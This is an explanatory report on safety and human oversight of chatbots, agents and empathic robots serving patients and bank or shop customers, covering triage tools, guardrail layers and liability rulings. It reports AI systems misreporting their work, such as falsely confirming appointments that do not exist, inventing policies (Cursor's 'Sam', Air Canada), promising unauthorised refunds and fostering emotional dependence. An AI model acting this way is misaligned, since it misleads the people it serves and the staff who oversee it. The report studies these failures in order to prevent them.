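# Chatbots and Empathic Robots for Patients and Customers: Safety and Human Oversight

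## Where these systems are used and how their conversations go wrong

Conversational systems for patients and customers are programs that talk with people on an organisation's behalf, by text, by telephone or through a robot. A hospital may use one to take a patient's history before an appointment, and a bank may use one to find out what happened to a missing card. The organisation that offers the system to the public is called the deployer. Another company has usually built the underlying software, which in most current systems is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce replies word by word.

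### The main uses

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs help and from whom, and health services have begun using software for the first round of it. In July 2026 the English health service announced that a triage tool in its NHS App would reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and all users by April 2028. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers. It then either directs the patient to a service, such as a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department, or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) adds that the tool can ask for photos.

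Other systems prepare a patient for a visit. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, with 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient had a typed conversation with AMIE up to five days before the appointment, and the doctor then received the transcript, a summary and a list of possible diagnoses.

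A system may also telephone patients after treatment. Dora, from the British company Ufonia, calls people who have had cataract surgery. In *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), Dora called about a hundred patients in Maastricht one week and four weeks after their operations. It asked about redness, pain, reduced vision, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the field of vision).

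The clearest figures on AI use for mental health support cover any tools people choose for themselves, whether or not a clinic provides them. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. In the previous year, 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice, and 9% had talked through personal worries with it as they might with a companion.

Customer service requests are typically smaller. The chatbot in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) deals with card-delivery problems at Nubank, a Brazilian bank, and shops use similar systems for refunds. Fraud reports are harder, because the customer is often upset and may not know what kind of fraud has happened. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), by researchers at the British bank NatWest, describes a system that asks a customer what happened, follows up on missing facts and routes the case to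 the right specialist team.

The systems used in elder care may be empathic robots, physical machines designed to respond to people's feelings or to seem to have feelings of their own. Paro, a robotic seal that moves and cries when someone strokes it, has been on sale since the mid-2000s.

### How many people use them

Three American surveys give similar estimates of how many adults use chatbots for health, allowing for the different periods they cover. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. They found that 34% of adults ever use chatbots for health, and 25% of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms. KFF found that 32% had used them for health in the past year. PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (2026) reports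 a Gallup poll from late 2025 in which about a quarter of adults had done so in the past 30 days. Taken at face value, these figures mean that most people who have tried a chatbot for health have used one recently. Use was more common among younger adults in the Pew survey, at 44% of those under 30 compared with 17% of those 65 and over.

This evidence mainly shows demand. It does not show how many people talk to a system that their own hospital or bank runs. For that, we have to rely on deployers and suppliers, who tend to count the people with access. Rapid Health's Smart Triage, a separate product, had opened round-the-clock booking through the NHS App to more than one million patients by April 2026, according to Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* (2026). The Paypers' *Starling Bank adds AI agent to detect romance and investment fraud* reports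 that Starling, a British bank, offers a scam-detection system to all five million of its customers. NatWest moved more gradually. NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology* reports that the bank had 21 customer journeys with generative AI by the end of 2025, up from four, and planned to give a more capable assistant to 25,000 customers in early 2026.

### Scripts, language models and agents

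A scripted chatbot chooses what to say from a fixed list. Dora is scripted, although it uses machine learning to interpret answers. A classifier sorts each reply into a category such as "red eye" or "poor vision" and gives it a confidence score. If the score is too low, Dora asks the patient to repeat or rephrase the answer, up to twice. It then uses rules to choose the next question. Because Dora's list of sentences is fixed, the Maastricht team could confirm that every one had been translated correctly into Dutch.

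A language model composes each reply afresh, repeatedly estimating which words are likely to come next in the conversation and picking one. Its fluent text can be wrong because the same procedure produces both true and false sentences. "You have 30 days to return it" and "You have 60 days to return it" are equally good English, and a model without the shop's actual policy may still supply a number. Developers call such invented details hallucinations. Further training makes them rarer, as does having the model look up the deployer's documents before it replies, but it can still misread what it finds.

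An agent is a conversational system that can also act, for example by booking an appointment or issuing a refund. To be useful, it needs access to privileged tools, the live customer database and the institution's internal rules (*FraudBench*, 2026). For each request, it must decide which of the data it can see may be shared with the person it is talking to. An agent that gets the refund policy wrong can pay out money it shouldn't, where a chatbot would only misinform the customer. An agent that misjudges a caller's identity can disclose an account balance to a thief.

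In practice, one system can combine these types. AMIE runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, without extra medical training, but its designers steer it through five phases from intake to wrap-up, each with its own instructions.

Several parties share responsibility for any one conversation. In NatWest's new spending assistant, OpenAI is the model developer and NatWest the deployer. Staff have to take the cases such a system cannot finish, and only the customer is sure to be present throughout. In the AMIE study, a physician watched every chat live over a video call, with instructions to interrupt if there was immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, marked distress over the AI, potential clinical harm, or a request to stop. That is about as much supervision as a conversation can have, but it takes up a doctor who could have talked to the patient directly,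 so an ordinary service will have to make do with less supervision.

### Terms for getting it wrong

Under-triage means recommending less urgent help than the case needs, as when a chatbot tells a man with crushing chest pain to book an appointment for next week. Over-triage means recommending more urgent help than the case needs, such as sending someone with a cold to the emergency department. Escalation is the decision that a human should take over or review a conversation, as when the system alerts a nurse after a patient writes that she wants to die. Handover is the transfer itself, which goes well if the nurse arrives with the transcript and the patient does not have to start again.

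Sensitivity is the share of true risk cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of safe cases that it leaves unflagged. In Maastricht, 87 patients had both a Dora call and a telephone consultation with a clinician who did not know Dora's result. The clinicians found one patient with a potential problem. Dora flagged that patient, so its sensitivity was 100%, but it also flagged 50 of the other 86, so its specificity was 42%. Only one of its 51 alarms was true. This share, called the predictive value, falls when the risk is rare, even for a good detector.

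The perfect sensitivity is based on a single person, and the study's confidence interval runs from 21% to 100%. An earlier multicentre study of Dora found 94% sensitivity and 86% specificity, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*. The Dutch specificity was low partly because the designers set cautious thresholds and because any symptom left unclear, or any question Dora could not answer, counted as a potential concern. A clinic using Dora this way would still have to call back more than half of its patients.

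### Three kinds of failure

The conversations that follow are invented, but each is of a kind that deployers have to plan for.

The first ends in wrong advice. A woman asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and it gives the usual adult dose. She adds that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and it replies, "That's fine, just take it with food." Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The wording of the second reply gives no sign that it is less reliable than the first.

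Conversations can also go wrong by encouraging emotional dependence. For example, a widower writes every evening to his insurer's wellbeing assistant. One night he mentions that he skipped dinner at his daughter's because talking here is easier. "I'm always glad to hear from you," it answers, "and I'll be here tomorrow." The reply contains no medical error, and he would probably give the service the top rating. But his reliance on the assistant for company is displacing human contact, and the reply encourages that reliance.

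Escalation fails when a conversation needs a human and the system does not bring one in. For example, a customer tells her bank's chatbot that a man from "the security team" is on the phone and wants her to move her savings. The chatbot correctly explains how to add a new payee. She asks to speak to a person and gets a link to common questions. Her money is gone by the time a staff member reads the conversation.

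No one has a good estimate of how often such things happen. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, whose researchers screened some 3,700 records up to August 2026, notes that systematic reviews repeatedly find that hardly anyone assesses these systems after release. The available figures measure different things. The same paper cites an audit in which experts rated about half of the answers from five general chatbots as problematic, though the questions covered topics where misinformation is common. In the Gallup poll, described in West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), 11% of recent users said that AI had given them health advice they believed was unsafe. This figure excludes unsafe advice that users did not recognise.

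Serious recorded harm is much rarer. *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, by the computer scientist Ehud Reiter, cites a Danish study of psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025. The study found 38 cases in which chatbot use had done harm, for example by strengthening delusions, which is fewer than 0.1% of the service's patients. The true number is probably higher, since a case was recorded only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* reports that the patient-safety organisation ECRI nonetheless ranked misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026.

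### Why a conversation is hard to oversee

A program that reads an X-ray gives one output, which a radiologist can compare with the right answer, but a conversation has no single output to check. Risk can build over several turns, as it did for the woman on warfarin. Her first question was harmless, and the danger came from combining it with her second message. A check that looks at one reply at a time would also need the facts from earlier turns.

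These systems also rely on what people tell them, and people leave things out. In Maastricht, two patients told Dora that they had new floaters. Dora failed to catch their answers and asked again, as its protocol required. Both then said no, and Dora recorded no floaters. Four weeks after surgery, three patients without symptoms turned out to have inflammation that no question could have revealed, because only a slit-lamp examination could show it.

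Some people deliberately withhold information from chatbots. Among Americans aged 50 and over, 69% are not comfortable sharing personal health information with an AI health tool, according to AARP, an association for older people. But 18% of recent users in the Gallup poll turned to AI because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. So a deployer cannot assume that people will tell a chatbot either more or less than they would tell a nurse.

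A reply that sounds kind or expert can change what people disclose next and how far they believe the answer. The AMIE study offers weak evidence of this effect. Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat, but a physician had discussed the conversation with them and corrected any errors before they filled in the second questionnaire, so some of their new confidence may have come from the physician. Brodeur and colleagues also cite evidence that patients cannot always tell adequate medical advice from inadequate advice, so satisfaction scores are a poor substitute for checking what the system said.

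### The case for deployment

One argument for these systems is that human care is often hard to get. Americans wait 31 days on average to see a provider, and 100 million lack a usual source of care, according to TechTarget's *Are AI chatbots exposing healthcare's patient engagement limits?*. In the Gallup poll, 42% of recent users said they had wanted help outside business hours, and 16% said they could not reach a provider. Staff shortages will probably make access worse. Wanten and colleagues expect that by 2035 there will be too few eye-care workers to meet demand.

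Automated calls can also reach people whom staff would never have time to phone. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* reports that in one bowel cancer screening programme, 18.2% of Spanish speakers accepted a home test after an AI system called them in their own language, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the language of the call may not explain the whole gap.

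British bank customers lost £576.4 million in 2025 to scams that tricked them into sending money themselves, 19% more than the year before. NatWest's researchers describe sorting fraud reports by hand as slow and stressful for customers and staff. Their system raised classification accuracy by 30.6% in tests using historical cases and simulated customers.

Reiter argues that people who switch from TikTok to a chatbot for health information are probably safer, because anyone can post anything on social media, while engineers can at least work on a chatbot's errors. In a later KFF poll, only 36% of those who got health information from social media said they usually or always checked it with a doctor. Among people who had used AI for physical health, 58% said they had later seen a doctor or other provider about it. The questions were worded differently, so these figures are only loosely comparable.

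How much of this applies to a particular deployer depends on what its system replaces. At three in the morning the alternative may be TikTok or nothing, but at ten on a weekday it may be a trained receptionist or nurse, and then the system has to be about as good as they are. The NHS trial cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29% at one Sussex practice with 23,000 patients, who can still telephone if they prefer. The shorter queue helps those still in it, but the figure doesn't measure whether the app sent its users to the right service. Not everyone thinks software is the right remedy. Nicole Lamoureaux, who heads the US association of free and charitable clinics, told TechTarget that heavy use of AI shows "a broken healthcare system" and that fixing it should include wider insurance coverage, although she also thinks clinics would be foolish to ignore chatbots.

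## Choosing the conversations and limiting what the system may say

A deployer first has to decide the system's scope, which is the people it may talk to, the topics it may discuss and the actions it may take. The deployer then needs software to enforce that scope, because a language model will produce a fluent answer to almost any question, including those nobody meant it to handle.

### Setting the scope

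*Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a study of patient-support chatbots under EU medical-device law, lists seven design questions that also work as a checklist for scope. Does the chatbot serve one group of patients or the general public? What kinds of questions does it handle, and how directly can its replies steer treatment? Does it only respond, or does it also volunteer information? What data does it need, and how can anyone trace where an answer came from? The seventh question is what the chatbot does when someone mentions sensitive health information that it never asked for. (The answers also affect whether the law treats the chatbot as a medical device.)

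Deployers need a plan for what callers disclose unprompted, because callers don't keep to the chosen topics. The American company Hippocratic AI runs Polaris, a telephone system that books appointments, among other jobs. Patients mention symptoms in 2.74% of its scheduling calls, according to *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026). One caller described several recent falls, a blow to the head, a painful hip and severe weakness, and Polaris transferred her to a staff member. If Polaris had been limited to booking appointments, with no rule about symptoms, it might have offered her the next routine slot.

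Deployers of health chatbots often distinguish general information from personal clinical judgment and definitive diagnosis. *Consumer AI Is Healthcare's New Front Door. Who's Deciding What Happens There?* (Mulè, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a cough, fever and aches whose chatbot has suggested pneumonia. A viral illness could cause the same symptoms, and telling the two apart takes a physical examination and a decision about tests. Mulè thinks AI can do much of the explaining in medicine but none of this judging. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion as an executive at Carbon Health, which sells medical visits, but the pneumonia example is sound regardless of that interest.

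General information and personal advice are harder to separate in the wording of a reply. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for patient-facing agents, has marking criteria that accept "your provider may recommend..." and reject "take X instead of Y". The criteria also require the agent to check the patient's own medications, allergies and conditions before giving guidance. An agent can therefore tailor its answer to one patient's records and still pass, as long as it words the answer as general information. For example, if it tells a woman on warfarin that patients on warfarin commonly avoid ibuprofen, she has received personal advice despite the general wording.

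Hiding a patient's records from the system would keep it from making judgments about her case, but it might then give her the usual adult dose with no warning. Printed leaflets list the exceptions next to the dose for every reader. A chatbot limited to general information can do the same, though its answers would be longer.

Customer service has similar levels: stating a policy, applying it to a case, and making an exception. The replies in this table are invented.

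| Pharmacy chatbot | Shop chatbot |
|---|---|
| General information: "Ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in people who take warfarin." | Stating a policy: "You can return items within 30 days of delivery." |
| Personal judgment: "You should take paracetamol instead." | Applying it: "Yours arrived 12 days ago, so you can return it." |
| Definitive diagnosis: "You have pulled a muscle." | Making an exception: "You're late, but we'll refund you anyway." |

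The comparison fails in one respect, because applying a returns policy may need only a date and a subtraction, while choosing a painkiller for a particular patient is rarely that simple. Ordinary code does the subtraction perfectly, so a shop can safely include returns in what its chatbot handles. Making an exception to the policy requires authority more than knowledge. The chatbot may have all the relevant information about a late return and still lack the authority to refund it.

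When a question is at the edge of its scope, a system needs some option besides answering and refusing. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system in commercial use that may respond to an ordinary question in only three ways: answer from approved text, ask for a missing fact, or hand over to a human. Ordinary code counts the clarifying questions and stops them at a limit, so that a confused customer isn't asked for clarification indefinitely.

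### How narrow to go

In *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, Ruani, a health misinformation researcher at University College London, argues for narrow systems. General chatbots, in Ruani's view, answer when they should warn or decline. One man asked ChatGPT for a substitute for table salt, and it suggested sodium bromide. Weeks later he was in hospital with bromide poisoning. A system built for one purpose can limit its topics and follow clinical standards.

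Ruani's example of such a system, Google's MedLM, summarised notes for clinicians and is no longer supported, so it is weak evidence about chatbots for patients. A narrow service also does not need a narrow model. For example, Google's AMIE runs on a general model with instructions for each phase of the conversation. Limits of this kind could provide the safety Ruani wants, if the model keeps to them.

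Some deployers start narrow and widen the scope as results come in. WellSpan Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in Pennsylvania and Maryland, first had its Polaris-based assistant answer questions about opening hours, directions and parking. It later added routine and urgent primary care appointments. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the assistant eventually handled more than half of the appointments booked by phone. Staff had written and reviewed test conversations and decided where to send clinical or urgent matters.

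In October 2026, Bruce reported in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other American health systems still ruled out some uses of AI. A separate survey gives some idea of what worries such leaders. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, 62.5% of respondents named misinterpreted data as the top risk when AI works without human oversight, and 75% relied on people to validate its output. All the survey's published percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so it may have had as few as eight respondents.

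### Cataract calls as a narrow clinical case

Dora, Ufonia's automated caller, has a very narrow scope. It phones only patients whose cataract surgery was uncomplicated, and it can recommend only discharge or review by a clinician.

*Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024) provides the main British evidence. Dora called 202 patients in London and Oxford while an ophthalmologist listened live and made a decision without seeing Dora's. The ophthalmologists wanted to review 64 patients, and Dora flagged 60 of them, which is the 94% sensitivity mentioned earlier. They would have discharged 131, and Dora agreed on 113. A clinician rang the four patients Dora had missed and found that none needed further review.

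The study excluded people with significant other eye disease, cognitive difficulties, hearing impairment or limited English, so these numbers may not apply to them. No patient in the study had a detached retina or endophthalmitis, a dangerous infection inside the eye, so the 94% figure provides little evidence about whether Dora would catch the complications that matter most. A hospital would want that evidence before relying on the calls alone.

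The narrow script caused errors of its own. Dora detected only 8 of the 12 vision problems that the ophthalmologists noted. The researchers concluded from the transcripts that a yes-or-no question may have made it hard for people to describe subtle changes in their sight. Dora also had trouble interpreting answers such as "no, yes".

The Dutch study of Dora helps to explain why such systems raise so many false alarms. One week after surgery, clinicians who listened to recordings of Dora's calls judged that about 44 of 100 patients needed review, based on percentages published by Wanten and colleagues. Clinicians who telephoned the patients had found one potential problem. The listeners heard the same answers as Dora and mostly agreed with it, so most of the extra alarms probably came from the script's questions and thresholds, and far fewer from Dora misunderstanding people. Clinicians on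 the phone can also ask follow-up questions that listeners to a recording cannot, such as how bad the redness is and whether it is improving.

Even so, narrow calls can save a lot of work. Meinert and colleagues estimated staff savings of £35.18 per patient at the London hospital, not counting the cost of Dora itself. Oxford University Hospitals has since made an updated version its default assessment for thousands of patients after cataract surgery, and also uses Dora to ask screening questions before the operation.

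Ufonia now plans to relax the limits on what its system may say. In a coming trial in ten languages, a language model will talk with patients and answer their questions, while a fixed algorithm will still decide who passes and who needs attention (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*). Clinicians will review the reports. This should help with answers like "no, yes", because the model can ask what the patient means. It also creates a new risk, since the algorithm will depend on the model's summary of what the patient said.

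### The checks in the order a message meets them

When a language model generates the replies, the deployer can no longer read every possible sentence in advance. The system therefore needs guardrails, which are checks outside the main model that block, change or flag its inputs or outputs. Polaris has an unusually large set, with more than thirty supervisor models that check for particular problems while a core model handles the conversation.

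**Input filter.** The first check sorts or blocks incoming messages. In the system that Wu and colleagues describe, a language model assigns each message to one of seven categories, and the system blocks messages that break the rules. Detectors for signs of crisis also belong at this stage. A telephone system must transcribe the caller's words correctly before filtering them. Speech recognition may transcribe the Spanish "sí" as the letter C, and every later step then uses the wrong answer. Polaris reads names, dates and medications back to the caller and records them only if the caller confirms them.

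**Retrieval of approved text.** The system next searches the deployer's own documents for passages that bear on the question, and the main model answers from those. If the search picks a related but wrong policy, the system will mislead the customer even though it quotes that policy accurately. When Wu and colleagues tested their search on 309 past customer queries, the correct entry was among the top 50 candidates 97% of the time, but the ranking step put it first in only 56% of cases. Using a different language model for the final choice changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the team worked on the ranking instead.

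**Main model.** The model now drafts a reply, following instructions about its role, tone and limits. These instructions are the weakest form of control, because the model may stop following them in a long conversation. Mukherjee and colleagues cite this as a reason not to rely on a single model, however capable.

**Specialist checkers.** Each Polaris supervisor has a smaller job than the core model. For example, one looks for possible overdoses, another for over-the-counter drugs that are unsafe with the patient's condition, and another for cases that need a human. Some guide the core model while the call continues. Others take longer, and the system pauses for them before a sensitive action. For answers drawn from documents, one checker discards irrelevant passages before the model writes, and a second compares the draft with the remaining passages and sends it back for revision if anything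 in it is unsupported.

**Preconditions on actions.** Before an agent's request reaches the booking or payment system, code can check that the caller has proved their identity, that the values in the request make sense, and that the rules allow the action. This check doesn't depend on what the model has inferred or how persuasive the caller was.

**Confirmation that the action happened.** A model can tell a patient "You're booked for Tuesday" when no booking exists. In audits of thousands of scheduling interactions, Polaris did this 0.49% of the time. A live checker that looks for the appointment in the clinic's calendar cut the rate to 0.13%. At that rate, 13 of every 10,000 such calls would still end with the patient wrongly believing they had an appointment. Further checks after the call found the remaining errors within minutes, which gave staff time to call the patient back.

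The output filter is the last check on a reply before it reaches the customer. It checks for content that earlier steps should have blocked, such as another person's details or a forbidden promise. In a voice system, it has very little time because it must finish before the reply is spoken.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared error rates for the core model alone and the full system. They included GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, because many voice products use it.

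| Type of error | GPT-4o | Polaris core model alone | Full Polaris system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medications | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Lab results and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Escalation to a human | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Clarifying unclear speech | 24.6% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Recognising medical speech | 12.8% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Hippocratic AI measured these rates itself. For the first three rows, it audited past calls with real patients, using licensed American doctors and nurses as judges. It had also run more than 500,000 test calls with clinicians. The company has an interest in the result, and the table gives neither sample sizes nor margins of error. The drop from the core model to the full system is so large that bias probably doesn't explain all of it, but 0.01% is too precise a figure to accept without more evidence.

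The escalation figure is easy to misread because few calls require a human. In August 2025, 0.77% of connected calls led to an escalation. If the 0.07% is a share of all calls, there was about one escalation error for every eleven escalations. Some of those errors may have been unnecessary escalations, and Hippocratic AI classed all of them as harmless. But a deployer should still ask a supplier what share of the callers who needed a human reached one, because this can't be worked out from an error rate over all calls.

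These figures are for Polaris 4. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 5.0* presents a successor that keeps the arrangement of specialised support models.

### A refund request outside the policy

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's chatbot: "I was in hospital most of last month and missed the deadline. Can I still return my headphones?" The written policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, and her headphones arrived 41 days ago.

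The input filter should label this as a refund request. A crude filter might react to the word "hospital" and tell her to consult a doctor.

The search then retrieves the returns policy, and perhaps the policy on faulty goods, which allows more time but doesn't apply. The main model receives the right text but drafts, "I'm so sorry to hear that. Since you were in hospital, we can extend the deadline for you." This is a natural reply because plenty of shops would extend it. A checker compares the draft with the retrieved text, finds nothing about extensions, and sends the draft back to the main model. The second draft explains that the deadline has passed and that the chatbot can't make exceptions, and offers to pass her request to a colleague who can.

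If the first draft had reached the customer and the model had also tried to issue the refund, the precondition would have stopped the payment, because 41 is more than 30. The customer would have a written promise but no money, which is arguably worse than a plain refusal. So the checks on what the model says and what it does have to agree.

She accepts the offer. The chatbot must receive a case number from the shop's system before it tells her that a colleague has her request, because a promise to pass something on can be as false as an invented appointment. The output filter checks the final message for private data and any hint that she is certain to get her money.

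A staff member now decides. If staff approve nearly all requests like hers, the shop can add hospital stays to the policy, and the chatbot then only has to apply a rule. Exceptions that staff have already settled are a good place to look for more requests the chatbot could handle.

Wu and colleagues offer some evidence of how well this general type of system works. After launch, their reviewers rated 89.52% of its sessions as accurate, compared with 79.00% for an older system that relied on retrieval alone. About one session in ten was still wrong, and the evaluation did not fully cover the business rules and actions, the parts a refund depends on most.

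In April 2025, a support chatbot for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, invented a policy, and nothing stopped the reply from reaching a customer. Users had found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to support, the chatbot, signing itself "Sam", replied that a subscription covered only one device. The reply spread online, and customers said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, then apologised and explained that the answer had come from an AI support bot. A check against Cursor's real policies would have found no such rule. Preconditions on actions would not have helped, because the bot took no action and all the damage came from its reply.

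### What tight limits cost

Limits on what a system may say can leave people without help. If a patient asks at night about a missed insulin dose and the system tells her to contact her doctor, it has stayed within its scope, but she still has to guess what to do. Predictable questions just outside the scope therefore need prepared answers too, such as an approved paragraph on missed doses or the number of an out-of-hours nurse.

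Rigid conversations are also harder on some people than on others. One participant in the British Dora study, who had autism, was "extremely distressed by the whole experience" because the call gave no chance to ask relevant questions. About half of the 20 patients interviewed had concerns about using Dora for people with complications, and several wanted it to transfer worried patients to a person. Patients excluded from the study because of language or hearing could also be worse off if a hospital reallocated staff time to fit the automated calls. Offering the calls in more languages would help some of them. Sevgi and colleagues consulted seven Turkish-speaking adults in London, who found automated calls in their own language acceptable on certain conditions, including access to a clinician for complex problems.

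Every check takes time, and people notice pauses quickly on the telephone. The Polaris core model typically starts its reply after about 0.4 seconds. Mukherjee and colleagues contrast this with 2 to 22 seconds for several leading models of 2025 that scored highest on a test of emotional support. Their results table has no matching figure for the full system, so it doesn't show how much delay the supervisors add. To limit delays, Polaris does some of its checking after the call. This works for a form or an appointment that staff can correct later, but not for a dangerous dose that the patient has already taken.

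A checker may also miss the same errors as the main model. If both learned from similar text, both may accept the same false statement about a drug. The fall in Polaris's escalation errors from 7.4% to 0.07% suggests that the other components missed only about one in a hundred of the core model's mistakes that the auditors could recognise. The table would not include errors that the auditors also overlooked.

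Checkers also inherit mistakes made earlier in the system. The speech-recognition row of the table is 7.3% with or without the supervisors, because thirty models reading the same wrong transcript cannot recover what the patient said. Mukherjee and colleagues traced the errors in completed forms to speech recognition or faults in the surrounding software in 60% of the affected calls, and to the model that filled in the form in 40%.

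Adding another language model is unlikely to fix errors like these, and a different kind of check usually helps a deployer more. Software can check whether an appointment is in the clinic's calendar, and a sympathetic story does not change the result of a date comparison. The system can also read a medication name back so that the patient can say if it is wrong.

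## Disclosure, licensing and liability

A deployer's legal duties depend mostly on what its system is for. A shop that runs a refund bot has few, whereas Illinois bans therapy by chatbot. But whatever the use, the deployer may be liable for what the system tells people.

### Liability for what the system says

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt searched Air Canada's website the same day for a bereavement fare from Vancouver. The site's chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on bereavement travel that ruled out claims after the journey. Moffatt bought full-price tickets each way and applied for a refund well within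 the 90 days. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt claimed C$880. The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements, and found all of them more likely than not:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was a company serving a consumer.
- The chatbot's statement was inaccurate.
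- Air Canada made the statement negligently, since it had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it. A customer has no way to know that one part of a website is right and another wrong.
- The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all of it. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, but that defence failed because it never produced them.

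Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Two slips of addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20, going by the fares set out in the decision.)

The ruling is a weak precedent. It does not bind other courts, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. An employee represented the airline, and Moffatt acted alone. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman regrets that the decision gives little reasoning on negligence. Air Canada offered no evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot. With that evidence, it might have argued that it had given a wrong answer without being careless. Sookman also cites a report that the chatbot did not use AI. If so, the case applies old law on programmed computers and gives little guidance on language models.

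In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held the cosmetic clinic Aesthetify liable for its chatbot's false answers. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had sued after the chatbot answered three questions about whether the clinic's two celebrity directors were medical specialists. Each time, it said they were and offered an appointment. Neither man had specialist training, and two of the three specialist titles in question do not exist. The clinic argued that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own web texts, which contained no such error. The court reasoned that the chatbot was nonetheless a technical means the clinic used to talk to customers, so the false answers were the clinic's own misleading commercial conduct.

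After the association complained, the clinic had instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally and added a filter for the German word for specialist. The court took these easy changes as proof that the clinic controlled the chatbot, and said the clinic could reasonably have made them before launch, since patients were bound to ask about qualifications. Deployers should expect the same reasoning about any obvious guardrail they add only after a complaint. The court did not decide what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

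The association won €260 in costs and an injunction that carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each future breach. No patient had to show a loss. Careful testing would not have protected the clinic, because the finding did not depend on carelessness. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a possible trend in which companies are in effect strictly liable for what their chatbots tell consumers. The ruling was not final in mid-2026, and Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) notes that the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because of the question's significance.

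Two other German rulings are less relevant to customer advice because they concern false claims that AI systems made about third parties. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a Hamburg decision against the operator of the Grok chatbot, after the chatbot falsely claimed that an association received government money. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports that a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over false claims its AI search summaries made about two publishers.

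DLA Piper found no similar American decision as of June 2026. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, already bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

Some disputes over chatbot errors never go to court. In 2026 a Canadian BMW dealership's chatbot misread the C$27,162.79 a customer owed as the amount the dealership would pay. The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (2026) reports that the dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it.

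A deployer that loses a lawsuit to a customer may try to recover the money from its supplier. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect courts to place the risk first on the company using the technology, particularly when the claimant is a consumer, and expect harder disputes when one company builds a tool and another uses it. The deployer and supplier should therefore agree on who pays for a false answer when they sign the supply contract.

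None of these rulings involves a patient injured by a chatbot's advice. Such cases will become easier to bring in the EU under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, including medically recognised psychological harm, without proof of negligence. A deployer that markets a system under its own name can count as the manufacturer.

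### Whether a disclaimer is enough

Many chatbots carry a warning such as "AI can make mistakes", backed by a longer exclusion of liability in the terms of use. Deployers have a reasonable case for relying on these disclaimers, because negligent misrepresentation requires reasonable reliance, and a customer who has read a clear warning has less reason to rely on the reply. *Moffatt* did not settle the point, because Air Canada did not produce its tariff and, as Sookman observes, does not appear to have relied on any website disclaimer. One could also argue that deployers will withdraw useful services if they must pay for every error, and that a warned customer can check an important answer herself.

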